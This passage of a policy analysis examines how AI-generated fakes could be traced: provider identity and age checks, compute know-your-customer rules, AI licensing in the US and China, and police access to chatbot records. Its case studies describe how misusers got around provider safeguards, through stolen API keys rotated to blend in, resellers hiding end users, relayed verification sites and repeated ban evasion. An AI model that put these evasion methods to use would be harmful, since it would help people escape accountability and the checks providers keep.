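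The main reason for identity checks is to prevent abuse. In its April statement, Anthropic mentions fraud and violations of its usage policy, and Singh reports that OpenAI introduced its developer check to reduce unsafe use.

A related problem is that banned users come back, which can take only minutes if a new account needs just an e-mail address. A passport is much harder to replace, which seems to be why OpenAI limits each person to one account or organisation. According to its help page, Anthropic may also remove access after verification, for instance if the account's owner is under 18 or signed up from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve.

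Another reason for identity checks is export control, which restricts who may receive a technology. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, Anthropic could not reliably tell right away which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from all customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers to consider whether they need controls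 to establish users' nationality.

Shihipar denied that the new privacy policy was connected with the two models, and the dates partly support him. 新智元 reports that Anthropic e-mailed users about the policy on 10 June, two days before the order. The checks would also be poorly suited to enforcing the order, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, most of which don't show the holder's nationality.

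Checks made for these reasons can still help an investigator. If police trace a clip to an account that Anthropic has verified, they can seek the owner's name through legal process, an exception Anthropic makes to its promise not to share identity data. TechCrunch notes that Persona can also face US government demands for the data it stores. But a company that verifies only suspicious accounts will have no ID for most of its users. Someone who made a single fake clip of the candidate, without having attracted attention before, would probably be unverified.

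### Checks on buyers of computing power

Identity checks by AI providers do not cover people who run or train models without using those providers. People who do this on a large scale usually rent computers from a cloud company, so some proposals would require cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify customers who buy very large amounts of computing power and to report high-risk ones. Microsoft had suggested a similar duty a few months earlier, as part of a plan to license AI providers. Egan and Heim's threshold would be adjusted over time to cover only the developers of the most advanced models. They also saw an advantage over chip export controls, because a cloud company can cut off a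 customer at any moment, while an exported chip is hard to recall.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, whatever the size of the order, using details such as name, address, means of payment, e-mail address, phone number and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

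The proposal was meant to implement two presidential orders, Donald Trump's January 2021 order on identity checks and Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in force. By mid-2025 the department had not issued a final rule, so the proposed requirements were not binding.

The rule was aimed at foreigners but would also have affected Americans, because a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some evidence. Anthropic had the same problem in June 2026 and had to cut off both groups because it couldn't tell them apart.

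These schemes would do little about faked clips. Egan and Heim's threshold is far above what a voice generator needs, and neither scheme affects someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

### Proving age without proving identity

An age check is narrower than an identity check because it only has to establish whether the user is a child or an adult, which in principle does not require a name. Two state laws from 2026 show how this might work for chatbots.

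California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide, became law on 10 September with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Under section 21811 of the Business and Professions Code, chatbot operators can choose between determining each user's age and giving every user the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

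An operator first determines a user's age under another state law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which has apps ask the phone's operating system or app store for a signal giving the user's age bracket. As California passed it in 2025, the act has whoever sets up the device enter the age, without showing a document. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range even if it ignores the signal. If no signal is available, the operator uses a determination made under the state's Health and Safety Code.

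The second option, applying the children's protections to everybody, requires no age check, but few operators are likely to want it. By default, the protections limit chatting to one hour per session and two hours per day, and turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The operator can't change these defaults for a user until it actually knows that the user isn't a child, so adults who want to talk for longer would have to prove their age.

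New York's law puts more pressure on operators to check adults' ages. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) adds article 48 to the General Business Law. Section 1801 forbids operators to provide any of a dozen "unsafe" features unless they have used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

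Some of those features are common in general-purpose chatbots, including flattery, opinions the chatbot presents as its own, and the use of personal facts the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. An adult who wants a chatbot to remember a diagnosis from last week must first pass an age check. The law exempts customer-service bots, internal business tools, and research or technical assistants that can't discuss anything else.

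In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version of the bill seemed to require, in its definition of a minor, that the operator actually know the user's age, while other provisions made operators check everyone. The signed text still has both the definition and those provisions. Supporters such as the advocacy group Common Sense Media, in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), described the age checks as "privacy protective".

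The text gives them some grounds. Until the attorney general's own rules on age checks apply, section 1804 sets these conditions:

- Operators can't accept a user's own claim to be an adult, though they can accept a claim to be a minor.
- They must offer more than one method.
- At least one method must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator.
- They must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

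The word "either" makes the third condition weaker than it looks. An operator could meet it by offering its own face scan, which would require no ID but would let the operator see the user's face.

Whether an adult becomes identifiable depends on the method:

| Method | What the adult hands over | Who could learn the adult's name from the check |
|---|---|---|
| Age bracket sent by the device | An age entered at set-up | Nobody |
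| Prediction from behaviour | Nothing new, but the provider analyses use of the account | Nobody |
| Age estimate from a selfie | A picture of the face | Nobody directly, though a face can lead to a name |
| Photo of an ID | The full document | Whoever runs the check, until it deletes the image |
| Digital ID app | Confirmation of being over 18 | The app's operator, if it verified the person earlier |

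The methods that reveal the least about users are also the easiest to fool or the most likely to be wrong, and their mistakes push people toward methods that reveal more. If a prediction model wrongly classified 1% of 100 million adults as children, the other 99 million would not have to reveal anything more, but one million would have to either accept a child's version of the service or show their face or an identity document.

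Anthropic's age checks give it less information about users than its identity checks do. Claude users must be 18, and if Anthropic suspects that someone is younger, it disables the account and offers an age check by Yoti. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, users can choose a selfie, an ID or Yoti's app. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked the user's age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. For an identity check, Persona keeps the ID and selfie for a period that Anthropic sets, and Anthropic can look at them.

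An adult who uploads a passport for the age check is briefly identifiable to Yoti and has to trust it to delete the data. Leaks of ID documents from other services are a reason for caution. But if Yoti deletes the data as promised, police who later trace a faked clip to that account will learn from the age check only that the person who took it passed as an adult.

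## Licences for AI providers

An identity check affects only people who use a service that requires one. To check every user, a state has to control who may offer AI models, usually through licences. But most people who propose licences for AI worry mainly about other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and this affects which companies their schemes would cover.

### Where the state can require permission

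A licence is official permission without which an activity is illegal. An AI law could require one at three points:

- *Training a model.* A developer needs permission before it starts, usually only if the model will exceed some threshold of size or ability.
- *Offering a model.* A company needs permission before it lets other people use a finished model, whether it runs the model as a service or publishes the weights.
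- *Running a data centre.* The owner of the computers needs permission, and developers may train or run certain models only on licensed computers.

Each kind of licence would apply differently to the faked clip of the candidate. A licence to train models would not cover a small voice model below the threshold. A licence to offer models could cover every voice generator, however small. A data-centre licence would cover companies that host open-weight models for others, but not the faker's home computer.

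Filings, notifications and liability rules can look like licences. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a company must do if the authority never replies:

| Rule | If the authority never replies | List of permitted providers? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The company may not start | Yes |
| Filing | The company waits for its filing number | Yes, if it may not launch without the number |
| Notification | The company goes ahead once it has sent the notice | No, only a list of companies that reported |
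| Liability rule | The company needs no reply, but courts can make it pay for harm afterwards | No |

A liability rule also depends on tracing, because an injured person has to know whom to sue.

### Microsoft's blueprint of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, endorsed the idea in *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), a blueprint by its president, Brad Smith. The blueprint combined licences for models with licences for data centres, checks on customers and labels on content.

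Smith wanted to license only "highly capable" models, the few at the frontier of what AI can do. He proposed to identify them at first by the computing power used to train them. He expected that measure to go out of date as algorithms improve, so he wanted to replace it with a test of what a model can do. Companies that only build applications on a model would need no licence, but existing law would apply to them. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages still may not discriminate by race.

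A developer of a highly capable model would have to:

1. notify the regulator before a large training run;
2. assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities;
3. have its own staff and outside experts test the model before release;
4. limit who can use the model, and for what, according to the risk;
5. keep monitoring the model after release.

The developer could run the model only in a licensed data centre. To get that licence, the operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and perhaps show that it complies with export controls. The operator might also have to report customers whose computing use suggests that they are training a large model. Smith wanted the licences to be open to others besides cloud companies like his own. A power company could qualify with its own computers, and an AI developer could build its own data centre.

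The blueprint borrows from the know-your-customer rules that banks follow and extends them to three duties, which Smith calls "KY3C":

- *Know your cloud.* The developer of a powerful model must know which data centres it is using to train and run the model.
- *Know your customer.* The company that deals directly with a customer must know who that customer is. This could be the developer, the maker of an app or the cloud operator.
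- *Know your content.* A label or other mark must tell the public when something like a video or audio file comes from AI.

The duties to know the customer and the content would apply only in some cases. Smith attaches the customer check to cases such as "sensitive uses", and does not settle who would collect and keep the customer data. He asks for labels only in "important scenarios", and the label would show that AI made the content without identifying the user.

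Smith's plan might do little about the faked clip. He wants to leave most existing models alone, so a voice generator probably would not count as a highly capable model, and its provider might not need a licence. The provider would have to check its customers only if cloning a politician's voice counted as a sensitive use. The most certain result would be a label on the clip, which a faker would try to remove.

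Microsoft also had a commercial interest. It had built the Iowa data centre, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, where OpenAI trained its GPT models, and it could expect to qualify for any licence. This helps explain why critics say such schemes protect incumbents.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, recommended safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting by their developers, and possibly licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework in which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and providers would watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means. Three years later, Congress had still done little to restrain the industry, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial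 superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

### China's filing list

China already requires official clearance for many AI services. Under its interim measures on generative AI, providers must file services that have "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. These are roughly services that could sway public opinion or get people to act together. The provider applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, and the national office completes the filing.

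A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model has a lighter duty. It must register with the local office and, once the app is live, show users which model the app runs on and the filing or registration number.

The regulator announces new filings every two months. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert gives the figures for January to April 2026. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for May and June, by the end of which the total was 988. The latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 on 31 October.

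| Period | Services newly filed | Total filed | Apps newly registered | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2025 | 748 | 748 | 435 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, so the system has not limited the Chinese market to a handful of services. It may still be strict, because the notices leave out applications that were rejected or abandoned. They also count services rather than companies, and one company can file several.

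Filing gives the regulator a list of companies on which to enforce its other rules, including the duties to check users' real identities and to label what they generate, but it doesn't itself identify any user. App registration also helps investigators when a company builds an app on another firm's model. The app must name its model and show a number, so they can find both companies from the app.

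The list has gaps, though. Seven of the services filed in July and August run on users' phones, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the regulator's latest notice adds three more. If the model runs entirely on the phone, the provider may never receive the request and so be unable to log it. The filing duty applies only to those who provide a service to others, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home does not have to file.

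### The American order that rules out licences

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. A developer may then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify. If it is, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had wanted 14.

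Section 3(c) of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", so formally this is a voluntary notification with a waiting period. Just Security argued that month that Trump could not have gone further by himself, because compulsory permits would need a statute and the courts would quickly block them without one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nevertheless presents the classified test as groundwork for a compulsory system, since a regulator could use it to decide which models need a permit.

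Ten days after the signing, the government used a different power to issue the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while rivals offered comparable models.

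The legal basis was also weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export rules a strained fit for AI models, partly because the Trump administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for the limit, and Altman said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

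Later in July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases.

The US government completed its framework in early August and discussed it with company executives, but did not publish it. According to people familiar with the framework, cited in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the government asks for tests before release only from American companies whose closed models have the most advanced hacking abilities, which in practice means mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open-weight models from American companies are exempt. The Japanese trade site クラウド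 Watch called this a strange place to draw the line (*オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き*, 2026).

### Is it licensing in practice?

Several commentators think the US now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary approval system labelled as voluntary, and that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed this. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached the same conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

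Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case. He also wrote Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*, which the legal site Lawfare published in October, so the think tank and Lawfare are not independent sources here. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been justified. He argues that the steps amount to licensing in combination, because the government sets the standards, influences who gets early access, and has shown that it can take a model off the market. After what happened to Anthropic, he argues, companies will not treat the government's requests as optional.

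The evidence supports his view for the few companies the framework covers. OpenAI changed its plans and waited for an answer, as a company would under a licence. Ramkumar also reports that executives considered it risky to skip the voluntary review. But Anthropic's withdrawal followed an order about foreign users that the government applied after the launch, and one delayed OpenAI release is weak evidence of a settled system. The White House official's denial could be formally true if officials only make requests.

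If this is licensing, it lacks most of what people expect from a licence. The public cannot read the standards. Conner warns that the administration could secretly accept one political party as a trusted partner and refuse the other, or delay a company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested go ahead. He does not claim that either has happened. In China, by contrast, users can look up the filing number that the regulator issued to a service.

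### Bills before Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a draft that would create a power to block unsafe models, Stan reported. It would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. A company could challenge a block in federal court.

That combines a liability-style duty with a veto. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had not published a text, and Stan's account comes from Reuters' unnamed sources, so the details may change.

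A much stricter bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". The term covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

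After that pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti, which makes this a true licence to offer a model. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, refers less specifically to "model review processes". Individuals who evaded the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

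In September Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats, who retake Congress next year, argue that AI is developing so fast that action is needed, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). That may help bills like this one, but Trump would still have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto.

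### Why complete tracing needs a closed list

If twenty services in a country can clone a voice and nineteen of them verify their users and keep logs, someone who plans to fake a candidate's voice needs to find only the twentieth. The other nineteen will hold the names of many people who did nothing wrong. To catch the faker, the law must make it impossible or at least difficult to run the twentieth service.

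A closed list also helps an investigator who has an unlabelled clip. If every permitted provider has to search its records on request and none finds a match, the clip probably came from outside the system. Without a closed list, the investigator can conclude much less from the lack of a match, because the clip may come from a company that was not asked.

The more accounts the providers search, the more innocent people they match. If China's 1,245 filed services each had a million accounts, they would have about 1.2 billion in total. If they all used the 64-bit watermark that Jiang and colleagues tested, about one in 180 photographs not generated by AI would match some account, even with perfectly random bits. For a single service with 100 million accounts, the rate would be about one in 2,200. Investigators would do better to first use a file's statistical traces to narrow the search to a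 few likely models.

To close the list, a state would have to do three things:

1. forbid every company, including small ones, to offer a generative model without permission;
2. keep its residents from using foreign services that lack permission;
3. stop people from running open-weight models privately, or accept that it cannot trace what they make.

China goes a long way toward the first, at least for services that could influence the public. It also blocks many foreign websites, which helps with the second. The American schemes fall short at the first step, because all of them apply only to the most advanced models:

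| Scheme | What the state controls | Which users it would identify | What it requires of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's blueprint | Highly capable models and their data centres | Customers in cases such as sensitive uses | Labels in important scenarios |
| China's filing system | Public services that could influence opinion | None itself, but separate rules require real identities | App must name its model; separate rules require labels |
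| US order and practice in 2026 | Release of closed models with the strongest hacking abilities | No ordinary users, though officials influence which organisations get early access | Nothing reported |
| Senate draft | Release of the most advanced models | None reported | Nothing reported |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Development and deployment of advanced AI | None in the sponsors' summary | Nothing in the sponsors' summary |

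The thresholds suit the dangers these schemes address. Models that can break into a power grid are rare and expensive to train, so a regulator can watch the few companies that make them. Making a fake voice costs far less, as the one-dollar Biden robocall showed. A licence designed for tracing AI-generated content would have to cover cheap voice and image generators, but could leave out models whose main danger is hacking.

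Such a licence would cover far more companies and raise harder legal questions. American courts are suspicious of rules that require official permission to speak, and they usually insist on clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the state should build those protections into any licence for model weights, even though it is unsettled whether weights count as speech. An unpublished framework gives the public none of these protections.

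Open-weight models are also difficult to license. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published the weights, but only at the right points in the chain. Data centres would be one such point, since a licence could require companies that host open-weight models for others to verify their customers. Only people who run a model on their own computers would then be outside the licensing system.

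A state can make providers verify users or label content without licensing them, as China does with its identity rule and the EU with its marking rule. A licence adds a way to shut out companies that ignore these duties. A large enough fine could do much the same to a company with offices and money in the country. A service abroad can carry on without a licence unless the state also makes app stores, payment companies or network operators cut it off.

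## Would tracing make misusers answer for what they do?

If every permitted provider checked identities, police could put a name to the account behind a faked clip. Punishing the faker takes more than that. The case for tracing depends on six steps:

1. Somebody finds the content and sees that it is fake or harmful.
2. The content still carries a readable mark, or matches an entry in a provider's log.
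3. The mark or log entry leads to the right account.
4. The account leads to the real person.
5. The law can reach that person.
6. The punishment puts other people off.

The probabilities below are invented, to show how the first five steps combine when providers verify their users:

| Step | All misusers, on average | Careless half | Careful half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds the content | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
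| It has a readable mark or log entry | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| That leads to the right account | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The account leads to the real person | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The law can reach that person | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **All five** | **8%** | **31%** | **0.6%** |

Each step in the average column has a probability of at least 0.5, but the product of all five is only 0.081 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5).

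Multiplying the steps' average success rates can also mislead, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A careless misuser who uses their own account at home is easy to trace at every step, while a careful one with a stolen login and a foreign connection is hard to trace at most of them. If half of misusers are careless and half are careful, the law reaches about 16% of them, twice what multiplying the averages gives, and nearly all of those it reaches are careless.

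Identity checks improve only the fourth step. Suppose that without them police could trace an account to a person for 60% of careless misusers and 20% of careful ones. Adding the checks would then raise the share the law reaches from 21% to 31% of the careless, and from 0.4% to 0.6% of the careful. If the checks also drove a third of the careless to models that don't require identity checks, the gain among the careless would disappear.

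The sixth step differs from the others because one punishment can deter many people or none. If three in ten would-be imitators gave up on hearing of a punishment, any given clip would have about a 2% chance of leading to a punishment that deters a given imitator.

The Biden robocall shows how uncertain the fifth step is, even when the culprit is known. The US Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every criminal charge.

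### What providers learn without checking ID

AI companies publish reports on some of the accounts they ban. Most of the investigations behind them start when the provider notices suspicious behaviour on an account. The provider then looks for the content, so it doesn't need a watermark to trace it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single account wrote for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites shared hosting and were registered from France within ten weeks. On one day they posted almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency.

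In another case, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic produced propaganda for a local radio station. Investigators who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, alerted Anthropic and independently confirmed who was involved.

OpenAI's latest cases went less far. In October 2026 it banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that both groups hid their location with VPNs, services that route a connection through another country. OpenAI linked the Russian group to an organisation called Politology but did not firmly attribute the campaign to it. It thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire but couldn't identify the firm, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians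 and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

According to NPR, the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their bosses, and generating fakes was only a minority of their work. Tracing the fakes would have led to a small part of the operation, while the chats described much more of it.

Verified identities would have added little in the French and Central African cases, where Anthropic already had names. They could have added most in the Iranian case, but people who invent seven journalists and disguise their location are unlikely to hand over their own passports. An identity check might have kept them out or made them pay for somebody else's account, which would have been useful but would not have made anyone answer for the articles.

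These reports are a skewed sample because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases. They cover spies and professional criminals, but not a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate. Identity checks probably work better on such teenagers than on professionals.

The evidence may also be split between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that wrote video prompts in ChatGPT, apparently for use with other companies' models. A mark in the finished video would lead to the company whose model made it, while the prompt drafts were in OpenAI's logs.

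### Accounts in somebody else's name

An account can lead police to the wrong person even when the provider has checked a genuine passport. Developers connect their software to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anthropic found criminals stealing these keys from its customers and using them to run attacks. The stolen keys gave the criminals free computing power and helped conceal them, because the activity is logged under the key's legitimate owner.

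One French-speaking hacktivist used this method for a month against European political parties, media and think tanks. The attacker's software rotated between stolen keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners'. A log search would have led to the owners, and verified identities would have made it look more certain that they were responsible.

Resellers can also hide the people using an account. Anthropic found one account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Even a perfect identity check on that account would have identified only the reseller, not the people who typed the prompts.

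Criminals can hijack identity checks. One Russian-speaking group sent victims to a lookalike verification site that relayed everything to the real one. The victims completed a genuine check, and the group captured their documents and logged-in sessions. Anthropic describes this as part of the group's wider credential theft, but the method isn't specific to any one kind of service.

Banned users also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic now sometimes requires ID from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from countries it doesn't serve, and bans those that fail the check. This makes new accounts harder to open without requiring ID from every customer.

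Identifying misusers may not be enough to hold them to account. Anthropic banned a user, probably a consultant in Bamako, who had Claude help build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform let officers generate a dossier on any phone number without a court order. An identity check could have established who the user was, but the government that would have to prosecute was the platform's customer.

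### When police ask for chatbot records

Police can already get chatbot records, and at least one request for them started from only a few prompts. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses what Forbes called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. According to heise's *Precedent*, US investigators had been looking since 2019 for a person suspected of running at least 15 dark-web forums, some of which carried child abuse images.

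The case went like this:

1. An undercover agent chatted with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the crimes, as Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* points out.
2. The agent quoted these exchanges in an application for a warrant.
3. The warrant sought the names, addresses, payment data and other conversations of whoever had entered the prompts.
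4. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet of data. Its contents are not public.

The government has since arrested a suspect. Without the spreadsheet, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's data contributed. But the investigators needed wording distinctive enough to fit one account and a provider that kept its logs, not a watermark or an ID check by OpenAI.

Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly narrow. She worries instead about a "reverse prompt warrant", in which police seek everyone who typed a certain thing, as they have done with Google searches. With verified accounts, such a warrant would give police a list of legal names.

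OpenAI received only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Its law enforcement policy (OpenAI, 2025) requires legal process that identifies the account "unambiguously". An officer who has only the fake hospital clip can't meet that requirement until someone matches the clip to an account.

The legal basis is also somewhat unclear. Stanford CIS (2026), which published Pfefferkorn's essay, infers from the warrant papers that the government treats prompts and replies as stored communications. A US statute governs when police can force companies to disclose such communications.

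In other investigations the suspect is known, and the records are evidence of what happened before the crime. Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and prosecutors there have confirmed that relevant ChatGPT records exist, according to eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*.

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

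On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her stepbrother, and an educational assistant and five children at her former school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the attack without telling the police.

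Automated systems had flagged her conversations about gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed them. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), the company decided that the conversations did not meet its criteria for a report to police.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in September. The province's central allegation is that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

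OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the shooting on 7 December. It argued that it had no duty to warn like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

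The dispute over the first account is about whether the conversations were alarming enough to report, and verifying the user's identity would not have settled that. OpenAI has since changed its criteria. It told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account to police if it were discovered today, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

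The second account is better evidence for identity checks. OpenAI admitted in a letter to Canada's AI minister that its system for catching returning users had missed the account, and that it found the account only after her name became public. Limiting each person to one verified account would probably have blocked it, unless she had borrowed someone else's ID. Nobody can know whether losing access to ChatGPT would have changed what she did.

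British Columbia did not automatically get access to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs, even though the shooter's name was public. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A federal judge later rejected an attempt to keep the conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

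### Where tracing would help most

Suppose a woman finds AI-generated sexual images of herself on a forum, posted under a made-up name. She can ask the site to remove them, but to hold the maker liable she has to find out who it is. American courts let her sue an unnamed "John Doe" and demand records from companies to identify the maker, but she has to specify which records she wants.

OpenAI's *Civil user data requests* asks litigants for enough information to identify the account, such as an e-mail address, and warns that a name, IP address or phone number alone may not be enough. The woman has only a picture, but if the provider could match it to an account through a watermark or a log, and had verified the account holder, she would have someone to sue.

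Her case also avoids several weak points in the six steps. She has already found the content, and the person responsible may well be an ex-partner, colleague or classmate who used an ordinary account and is subject to the same courts. Tracing could help her even if it doesn't work against spies. It won't help her if the images came from an open-weight model or a site that keeps no records.

Repeat offenders are another good argument for verifying users, because an ID check would make it harder for them to come back after each ban. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it calls "Stop News" in October 2024 and was banning its accounts again a year later, according to its report *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

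Fraud is a more mixed case. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude personas posing as people. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. The provider could see the scale of this, which no single victim could have done. But the studio got its access through resellers, so a check on the account holders might have identified only the resellers. Investigators can also trace the users' payments to whoever received them.

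### Making the provider or the platform pay

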